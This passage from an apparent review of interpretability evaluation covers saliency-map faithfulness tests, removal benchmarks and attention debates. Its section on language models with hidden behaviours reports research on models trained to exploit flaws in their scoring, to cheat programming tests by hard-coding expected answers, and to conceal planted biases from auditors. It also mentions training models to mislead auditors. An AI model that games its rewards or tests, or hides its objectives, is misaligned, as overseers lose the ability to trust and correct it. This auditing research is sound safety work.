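Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that do not produce heatmaps. One was TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. When the user tested for the tag, stripe and blur, TCAV detected the tag and stripe but not the blur. When the user tested only anatomical concepts such as the wrist, the results for spurious and normal networks were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than heatmaps did. A related method finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and did not work for the stripe or blur.

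The other kind used influence functions, which rank the training images by how much each affects the network's error on a given test image. If the test image had a tag, tagged images rose in the ranking, so someone who already suspected the tag could confirm it. Anyone who didn't suspect it might even be reassured, because in a spurious network more of the top-ranked images belonged to the same class as the test image, which is normally a good sign.

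### What 200 people noticed

In the same study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
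|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who used TCAV rejected the spurious network, and only when they had been warned. The explanations were still of some use, since people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the spurious network a point lower than the normal one. The difference was also one point with TCAV and a warning, but both ratings were lower. However, a median rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop someone from using a flawed network.

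The two parts of the study support a limited use of heatmaps. Someone who already suspects a visible signal can check whether the network's heatmaps highlight it in images that contain it. Because of the false alarms, they should then add or remove the signal and see whether the prediction changes, as is done to compute the spurious score. Heatmaps are a poor way to discover a signal that nobody has thought of, and an unremarkable heatmap is no evidence that a network does not rely on one.

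### A classifier that reads the explanations

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion by replacing the human user with a trained classifier. They planted a small square, a stripe or noise in two sets of computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. For each signal they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. The classifier learned to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 networks of each. The score is its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks, where guessing would give 0.5.

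| Explanation | Flat shapes: square | Flat shapes: stripe | Flat shapes: noise | 3D scenes: square | 3D scenes: stripe | 3D scenes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The classifier often succeeded even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to a class never associated with it. In these cases, its accuracy on heatmaps of the three-dimensional scenes was at least 98 per cent. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in such heatmaps that would alert a person.

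The two studies differ mainly in that the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tests whether explanations alert a person to a flaw, while the classifier's accuracy shows whether explanations contain any trace of one. The classifier also had information that the engineer lacks, because it was trained on 140 networks labelled as spurious or normal, all with the same planted signal. The signal was unknown only in the sense that the classifier was given no description of it. The accuracy figures do not show whether a classifier trained on squares would detect a stripe. Simple computer-generated images may also make the traces easier to find than they would be in X-rays.

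Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the older measures. They built artificial heatmaps that were either ideal or completely random. The cause-for-concern score was nearly the same for the ideal maps (0.991) and the random ones (0.996), whereas the classifier's accuracy was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the random ones. Adebayo's team, by contrast, had measured an SSIM below 0.001 between two images of random noise. The discrepancy may come from the constants in the SSIM formula, which push the result towards 1 when the values in a map are small. If so, SSIM scores from different studies are not comparable unless the maps have the same scale.

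### Can synthetic images reveal a planted trigger?

A heatmap can reveal a trigger only if the user has an image that contains it. Feature visualisation and related methods don't need such an image, so they could in principle reveal a trigger that is missing from the user's data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* using trojans, which are planted links between a trigger and a wrong answer.

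Twelve trojans were planted in an ImageNet classifier by altering a small fraction of its training images. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four changed the style of the whole image, for instance to the texture of jellybeans. The last four were ordinary objects, such as a fork that made the network answer "cicada". The patches and styles worked on 82 to 100 per cent of new images, and the objects on 31 to 43 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

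The team first tested 16 attribution methods on images that contained a patch, which gave the methods an advantage. Most still struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector.

They then tested nine methods of synthesising images. For each trojan, participants saw ten images made by one method and picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. One hundred people judged each method, and another hundred saw the images from all nine methods together.

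No single method enabled people to find the trigger more than half the time on average. The best methods included those that search for a patch that causes the wrong answer wherever it is pasted. Some use an image generator to make the patch, and another looks for natural images with a similar effect. One technique for visualising the output unit for the wrong class also worked fairly well, but a more common one showed no convincing success. Visualising units inside the network was less effective than visualising the output unit, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through many units together. No method succeeded on the style trojans. Showing people the images from all the methods together gave the best average result, though not by a statistically significant margin.

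The multiple-choice format makes these results look better than they would be in practice, where nobody supplies a list containing the right answer. The tests also specified which wrong class to investigate. But a method that scores below 50 per cent can still be useful to someone who treats its images as suggestions and tests each one on the network.

### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers also plant flaws in language models, usually by training them further on examples of an unwanted behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this objective. They then asked four teams who did not know the objective to find it, and three did. Such exercises are hard to repeat because the participants know the answer afterwards, and four teams are too few to show which tools helped.

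In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about AI regulation. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total. Half learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. Because many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, the team also trained them to conceal it, using either a milder or a more effective method.

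The agent, based on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if one of them was right. With chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time.

With the best tools, a helper model wrote many varied prompts and the agent read the answers, without examining the model's internals. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent when the investigated model continued raw text, to 53.2 per cent when it wrote the user's next message, and to 51.6 per cent when it continued an answer that the helper had begun. When the agent had to write such prompts itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

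Tools that use the model's activations helped only in some cases. For models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference for models trained on conversations and given the same concealment training. With the more effective concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The most harmful tool, which pushed activations in a direction meant to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent. The altered models' output often included confessions to faults they did not have, so the agent pursued false leads.

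SAEs helped little on average, but they helped a lot with one model, which was sceptical about AI regulation. The agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, many of which were about regulation and criticism of government. It did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 attempts with activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and in 15 with each of two tools that use a helper model.

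### From a useful clue to a correct diagnosis

Sheshadri and colleagues also gave each tool's output directly to a language model and asked it to guess the behaviour. Tools that did well in this simpler test did not always help the agent, and the team found several reasons why.

The agent never tried the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. Tools could also distract the agent from questions that would have worked. In other cases the agent had the right clue but did not recognise what it meant. For example, one model cheated on programming problems by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. An SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

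Recognising that a clue fits a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the clue. A researcher who already knows the planted flaw may therefore find a list of features much more revealing than an investigator who does not. A stronger agent might use the tools better, but it would also be better at plain questioning, so the comparison would have to be repeated.

### How realistic planted flaws are

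A planted flaw may be easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to create an unusually strong link between trigger and answer. Similarly, Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a language model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of its activations.

The training method also affects how easily interpretability tools reveal a planted quirk. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds large differences between models that learned the same quirk in different ways, even though they show it about equally often. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of these models with the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. The tool revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Damage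 from training can therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it is.

Planting a flaw can also put plain questioning at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues describe a model trained to decide whether to buy a car by answering only "yes" or "no". It gives no reasons when an investigator asks for them, but a version trained by another method can still explain its decisions. A comparison using the first model would underestimate what an investigator can learn from conversation.

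The most direct evidence on natural behaviour comes from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for unexpected answers that language models gave to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for producing random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error only once in 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

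An AI agent then had to predict whether an edit would change the behaviour. It did no better with activation oracles, SAEs or a tool that describes activations in words than with the conversation alone. The result was the same for two studied models and for agents from three companies. All three tools had, however, helped in earlier tests with planted flaws.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted quirks stand out because they activate concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt. If a model is hiding a secret word, an investigator can look for an active concept that the conversation does not explain. In the random number example, the cause was in the prompt, and the investigator needed to know that the names had produced the error. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but not the connection between them. For the tool that describes activations, the output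 included this connection for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This test is biased because it includes only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt. Interpretability tools might be more useful where no such edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well only because it detected signs of a test. But those cases also have no known answer to check the tools against.

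## Removing the parts of an input that a saliency map marks

Researchers can run a removal test on any network, whereas planting a flaw lets them know what a correct explanation should show only for the network they altered. If a saliency map marks the parts of an image that matter, deleting those parts should change the output more than deleting other parts.

### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two versions of the test. In the deletion test, a program removes an image's patches or pixels step by step, starting with those the map ranks highest. After each step it records the probability that the network assigns to the original class. A good map makes the probability fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so a good map gives a large area.

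Suppose an image has four patches showing a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. The network's probability for "dog" is 0.1, plus 0.5 if the head is visible, 0.2 if the body is and 0.1 if the grass is. The sky has no effect. The table compares a correct map with one that ranks the patches in reverse order.

| Order of removal | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
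| Head, body, grass, sky | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Sky, grass, body, head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.70 |

With $n$ steps and probabilities $p_0, \dots, p_n$, the area is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{p_0}{2} + p_1 + \dots + p_{n-1} + \frac{p_n}{2}\right)$$

A random order scores 0.50 on average. In the insertion test, the correct map gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, and the area under the curve is 0.70.

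Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that did not depend on human judgement. People can reject a faithful map if the network relies on the background. But a test without people cannot measure whether anyone learns from the map, and later experiments found that scores from such tests do not predict whether people do.

The curves also do not show how the network combines the patches. One network might need only the head to recognise a dog, while another might need both the head and the body. Removing the head first ruins the prediction in both cases, so their deletion curves are identical. Their insertion curves differ, but insertion curves cannot distinguish a network that needs only the head from one that needs either the head or the body. Even with four patches, the two curves together cover only 8 of the 16 possible combinations of visible patches.

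### Black patches and crossword puzzles

A convolutional network needs a number for every pixel, so a program must replace a patch of an image rather than delete it as it could a word. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that the replacement can add false evidence. For example, the network may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon. They therefore began the insertion test with a blurred image. They used a constant value for deletion because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

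Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of images given to ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. As they removed more patches, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With a quarter of the image gone, most predictions had little to do with those for the full images. This happened even when the team removed the least relevant patches first.

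In the four-patch example, suppose any black patch makes the network classify the image as "crossword puzzle" and lowers the probability of "dog" to 0.1. Removing the patches in any order then gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, with an area of 0.20. The correct map and the backwards map therefore get the same score, which is better than the correct map's score on the original network. A low deletion score is meaningless unless it is compared with the score of a random order on the same network.

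### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to solve this problem by training a network on images with missing pixels. Their method, ROAR (remove and retrain), takes the pixels that the saliency map marks as most important in every training and test image and replaces them with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the new network is still accurate, the removed pixels held little useful information that the remaining pixels lacked.

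Retraining makes a large difference. When the team replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet images, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. A network trained on such images reached 63.5 per cent, so most of the original network's drop came from the unfamiliar look of the images.

Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to three large collections of photographs. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels or an edge detector, and often did worse than random. Without retraining, the same three methods had seemed to work. SmoothGrad also failed, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging, and VarGrad computes the variance of the maps.

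*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result from another team, which used ROAR on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Removing the pixels marked by integrated gradients or guided backpropagation did not lower accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels were gone, whereas Grad-CAM and several other methods did find pixels whose removal lowered it.

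ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets. ROAR also tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose the original network recognises dogs only by their heads, and a faithful map marks the head. The new network can learn to use the body, so its accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem with redundant features and recommend removing different amounts of the input, since accuracy should drop once all the redundant parts are gone. A bad ROAR score is therefore weaker evidence against a map than it first appears.

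### Information in the shape of the hole

Retraining creates another problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, removing the pixels that a good map marks leaves a gap on the object's side. The new network can then answer correctly from the position of the gap alone.

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed that this happens with ordinary images. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the outlines of the removed areas. It reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for a network given the full images.

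Their remedy, ROAD (remove and debias), makes the holes hard to detect. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \frac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \frac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot detect the averages.

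This made the results more consistent. Attribution methods should rank similarly whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first. With a constant replacement colour and retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01, and with ROAD's replacement it was 0.61. The rankings with and without retraining also became similar, so Rong and colleagues dropped the retraining, which cut the time to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds. Some inconsistencies remained, but they point out that a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones, in which case the rankings should differ.

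*Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) points out that ROAD applies only to images, because it relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for groups of pixels that act together, uses ROAD because simple deletion distorts the images and ROAR requires retraining, which takes a lot of computation. *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) uses ROAD on satellite images of burnt land, but notes that it reduces some of the distortions without eliminating all of them.

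### Blurring a map improves its score

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more basic objection to both ROAR and ROAD. Blurring a finished saliency map uses neither the network nor the image, so it cannot add information about how the network works. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81.

The reason seems to be that blurred maps mark compact regions, while sharp maps mark scattered pixels, whose neighbours stay in the image and show nearly the same thing. Song and colleagues demonstrated this without a saliency map, on photographs of 200 bird species. A retrained network was 71 per cent accurate after they removed a random half of the pixels, but 28 per cent accurate after they removed a random rectangle covering half of the image.

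Hooker and colleagues used scattered pixels as their random baseline and noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. Part of the success of these two methods may therefore come from the shape of what they remove. A fairer baseline would remove random regions of a similar shape.

Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a map scores better after losing all its information about the network. An image has two independent pixels, and the first alone determines the correct label. The original map marks whichever pixel the network relies on, which may be the second. If a program changes every map to mark the first pixel, the maps no longer depend on the network. But the ROAR score improves, because removing that pixel always destroys the information about the label. ROAR measures how much the removed pixels reveal about the label, which can differ from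 how much the original network used them.

### The breast MRI study

Vision transformers process an image as a set of patches, which allows another way to remove part of the image. Attention masking excludes the chosen patches from the attention calculation, so no other patch receives information from them. Nothing has to replace the excluded patches, and the network stays the same.

Jain and colleagues tested a closely related technique, dropping patches from the transformer's input. The transformer often kept its original prediction after losing large parts of the image, and when the prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. They then removed the patches that LIME ranked highest. When they blacked out patches for ResNet-50, random maps changed its predictions about as quickly as its own LIME maps. The transformer's predictions changed fastest with its own LIME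 maps, followed by maps from a second transformer with the same design, and changed little with random maps.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared several kinds of replacement on one transformer that sorted breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". The black and white replacement values lay outside the range of the real scans. A third replacement was the darkest value in the scan itself. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better, for a random order and four gradient-based methods. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM, while Grad-SAM and gradient attention rollout combine gradients with attention weights.

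| Order of removal | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM's advantage over a random order depends on how the patches are removed. With black patches, Grad-CAM scores 0.347 and a random order scores 0.355, and the confidence intervals overlap, so Grad-CAM looks almost useless. With attention masking, the scores are 0.336 and 0.512, and the intervals are far apart. Grad-CAM's score hardly changed, but random removal did much less damage when it left no black squares.

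The black column resembles the crossword puzzle example. If the network gave the same output for every scan with black squares, its confidence in the three classes would add up to 1 and average 0.333, whatever that output was. All the scores in the column are only slightly higher than 0.333, which suggests that the black squares dominated the network's output early on, whatever their order.

Poolpol and colleagues consider attention masking the most principled of the four options. Replacement with the darkest value also shows a wide gap, which supports their conclusion about Grad-CAM. The order of the best methods is less certain, because Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tie in the deletion test with attention masking. Grad-CAM does slightly better in the insertion test (0.637 against 0.621), and rollout does slightly better if only the first 30 per cent of the deletion curve counts.

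The network was only 57 per cent accurate on the 116 test scans. A map can still be faithful to a poor classifier, but the methods may rank differently on a better one. The study also shows that a map's appearance is a bad guide to its faithfulness, because all the maps for the malignant class highlighted the lesion on a malignant scan, even though the methods' deletion scores differed considerably.

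### Maps for one class and maps for all classes

A Grad-CAM map is class-specific: it shows what contributed to one class, such as "malignant". A map of attention weights is class-agnostic, because the weights are the same whichever class the user asks about. The deletion test tracks the network's confidence in a single class, which puts class-agnostic maps at a disadvantage. Suppose a patch is strong evidence for "benign" in a scan that the network classifies as "malignant". A class-agnostic map may correctly mark the patch as influential, but removing it raises the network's confidence in "malignant", which worsens the map's deletion score.

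To compare the two kinds more fairly, Poolpol and colleagues made the class-specific maps class-agnostic by averaging them over the three classes, using the absolute values of the gradients. Grad-CAM's deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far below the 0.512 for a random order. Gradient attention rollout rose from 0.336 to 0.409. Two methods based on attention alone scored 0.407 and 0.413, clearly worse than the original Grad-CAM but better than its averaged version.

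Averaging the maps is only one way to remove the class information, and Poolpol and colleagues do not claim it is the best. Averaging may damage Grad-CAM in other ways. It made almost no difference for Grad-SAM and HiResCAM. Still, a table that ranks Grad-CAM above attention maps may reflect what each method is meant to show more than how faithfully it does so.

### How reliable the scores are

A method with a good average score may still produce a poor map of a particular image. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) tested whether removal scores rank attribution methods the same way from one image to the next. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is always the same and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. A common threshold for reliability is 0.65, but the highest value in the study was 0.48,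 which fell to 0.37 without the edge detector included as a baseline.

The average rankings also depended on details of the test. Gradient times input came first when the team replaced pixels with the average colour, but a version of SHAP came first when they used random colours. When they removed the least important pixels first, gradient times input came last and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low scores to plain areas, and replacing their pixels removes little that the network needs. Tomsett and colleagues used a single small network for CIFAR-10 and present their results as proof that such scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

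According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that pick out a few important regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely. The paper treats deletion as the better measure because it starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an image far from the real one.

Ju and colleagues go further, arguing that a removal test is itself an attribution method, so it measures only how closely two methods agree. They compared three methods on film reviews and could make any of them score best by changing how the test deleted or replaced words. A method that deletes one word at a time scored best when the test deleted words, and a method that averages over plausible substitutes scored best when the test inserted such substitutes. The third scored best when the test replaced the unimportant words with a meaningless filler token.

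They conclude that researchers should not use these tests to compare attribution methods. That is right for a general ranking, but too strict for someone with a specific question. For example, deleting a word is the right way to test whether the network's decision would change without it. Sarpong and Commey recommend that researchers report what they treat as the absence of a feature.

### When explanations of the same prediction disagree

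People often have several explanations of one prediction and no reliable way to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They cared mainly about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

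The researchers turned these concerns into measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires each feature to be in the same position. Suppose one explanation of a defendant's risk score ranks prior convictions first, then age and length of stay in jail, and another ranks age first, then prior convictions and sex. Feature agreement is 2/3, but rank agreement is 0 because neither shared feature is in the same position.

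They applied six methods to tabular data, news texts and photographs. For a network that classified news, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, the correlation between the pixel rankings of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a correlation of about 0.90, but these two ranked a few large segments of each photograph instead of thousands of pixels.

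Disagreement between two methods does not prove that either explanation is wrong, because the methods may define importance differently. Agreement is also only weak evidence that they are right, since similar calculations tend to give similar results. On the tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs strongly disagreed with each other.

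In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which one they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient times input in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was. Another third were that one explanation better matched the participant's intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method or the one easiest to use. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

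## Changing attention weights and internal activations

Removal tests change a network's input, but researchers can also keep the input fixed and change a number inside the network to see whether the output changes. An early dispute over this approach concerned attention weights, which many researchers had displayed as heatmaps over text and interpreted as the reasons for a prediction.

### Different weights, same prediction

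Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. For each word $t$ the network computes a list of numbers $h_t$, its hidden state. Attention mixes these into one summary, and the final layer sees only the summary:

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ add up to 1. The networks classified film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes, answered questions about texts, and predicted whether one sentence followed from another.

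Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should change it. They kept the hidden states fixed and shuffled each text's weights 100 times. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. Shuffling often hardly changed the output, and the search often found very different weights within this limit. In one negative film review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste". With other weights, it highlighted "was", but the output was still 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

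They also compared attention with the gradient. For film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 in the recurrent network and about 0.65 in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The correlation is probably lower in the recurrent network because its hidden state for each word also contains information about the surrounding words. Suppose the final layer would give a score of −4.0 from the hidden state of "waste" alone and −3.9 from that of "was", which includes information about nearby words. Any weighted average of the two would score between −4.0 and −3.9, so changing the attention weights would barely change the score.

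Changing the weights did change the prediction in some cases, such as when a network classified a patient as diabetic from discharge notes, perhaps because a few words in such notes are enough to indicate diabetes. Jain and Wallace also acknowledged that the network's own attention component might be unlikely to produce their alternative weights.

### Weights that a model could learn

*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) replies that a network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for every text. An average film review has 179 tokens, so their search could adjust 179 weights while keeping a single output number the same, and it is unsurprising that it succeeded. The paper also argues that attention can provide an explanation without providing the only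 one.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to text classification. The simplest replaces learned attention with equal weights for every token. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). Because the networks did not need attention on these datasets, Wiegreffe and Pinter did not count either as evidence in the debate.

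Another test measures how much attention weights vary when the same network is trained from different random starting points. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, so finding alternative weights for those patients is less impressive.

The remaining tests work together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained an adversary, a complete network that had to imitate the original's predictions on all texts while attending to different words:

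$$\text{loss} = \text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in attention}$$

They then gave various sets of weights to a simple network that looks at each word in isolation, to see which weights helped it. The table shows its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
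| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights are not arbitrary, because they helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself. The adversary's weights were much worse on three datasets. However, these adversaries were fairly extreme, and the one for diabetes was less accurate than the original (0.690 against 0.775). Useful weights are also not necessarily faithful. They mark informative words, but the original network may have relied on other words whose content had spread through the hidden states.

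Jain and Wallace's main finding held, but in a weaker form. On all four datasets, some adversaries matched the original model's accuracy with clearly different attention, though the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had found. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who treats attention as the only faithful explanation of a decision.

Later papers disagreed about the adversary test. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that an adversary forced to copy the original model's mistakes will tend to learn similar attention, so the test may miss alternatives. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the method failed to produce different attention on either question answering or inference between sentences. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) goes further, describing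 how to train models so that the attention weights they actually use could mislead an auditor.

### Attention in transformers

In a transformer, an attention map covers only one of many heads, a much smaller part of the computation than in these recurrent networks. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how researchers moved from reading attention maps to changing the heads, because a map alone cannot establish which components drive the output.

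*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example in which attention maps are uninformative. A language model was told not to use a certain word, and sometimes used it anyway. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the forbidden word, its average attention to that word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it obeyed. Its attention to "Do not" was 0.006 either way.

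In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in four small language models, before the softmax in every head. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent, but GPT-2 and the smaller of two LLaMA models made no better use of earlier text. The larger LLaMA may have become worse, and the results for OPT-1.3B roughly cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries in the text, however, improved the models' predictions at distances of 40 to 80 tokens. Dangal and Shakya conclude that such tokens matter because of what the model computes at their positions, rather than how much attention they get.

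Their experiment is stronger evidence that average attention is a poor measure of importance than that particular heads are unimportant. It raised attention everywhere at once, which could easily help some heads and disrupt others. They also confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions back, while the cases that failed to improve were at distances of 40 to 90.

### Swapping one activation

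Ablation disables a component by replacing its activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on an unrelated prompt. Activation patching uses a value from a related prompt chosen to differ in one respect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Suppose a model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome" is the sum of one component's activation and a contribution from the rest of the network:

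| Run | Component | Rest | Paris minus Rome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 3 | 1 | 4 | Paris |
| Colosseum | −3 | −1 | −4 | Rome |
| Colosseum, component ablated | 0 | −1 | −1 | Rome |
| Colosseum, component patched from Eiffel Tower | 3 | −1 | 2 | Paris |

The ablation shows that the preference for Rome depends partly on this component, and the patch shows that changing the component's activation can switch the answer from one city to the other. A heatmap or a list of top-activating examples shows neither, because it records what happened in a run without testing what would have happened if the component had been changed.

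Conclusions from changing attention weights or internal activations apply only to the changes and prompts tested. In Joshi and colleagues' refusal example, a successful edit does not show that the edited layer is the refusal mechanism or that the edit will work on new kinds of jailbreak. Different circuits may also explain the same results.

### A patch that opens an unused path

A feature may correspond to a direction in a component's activations, so researchers often patch one direction and leave the rest alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ gives

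$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

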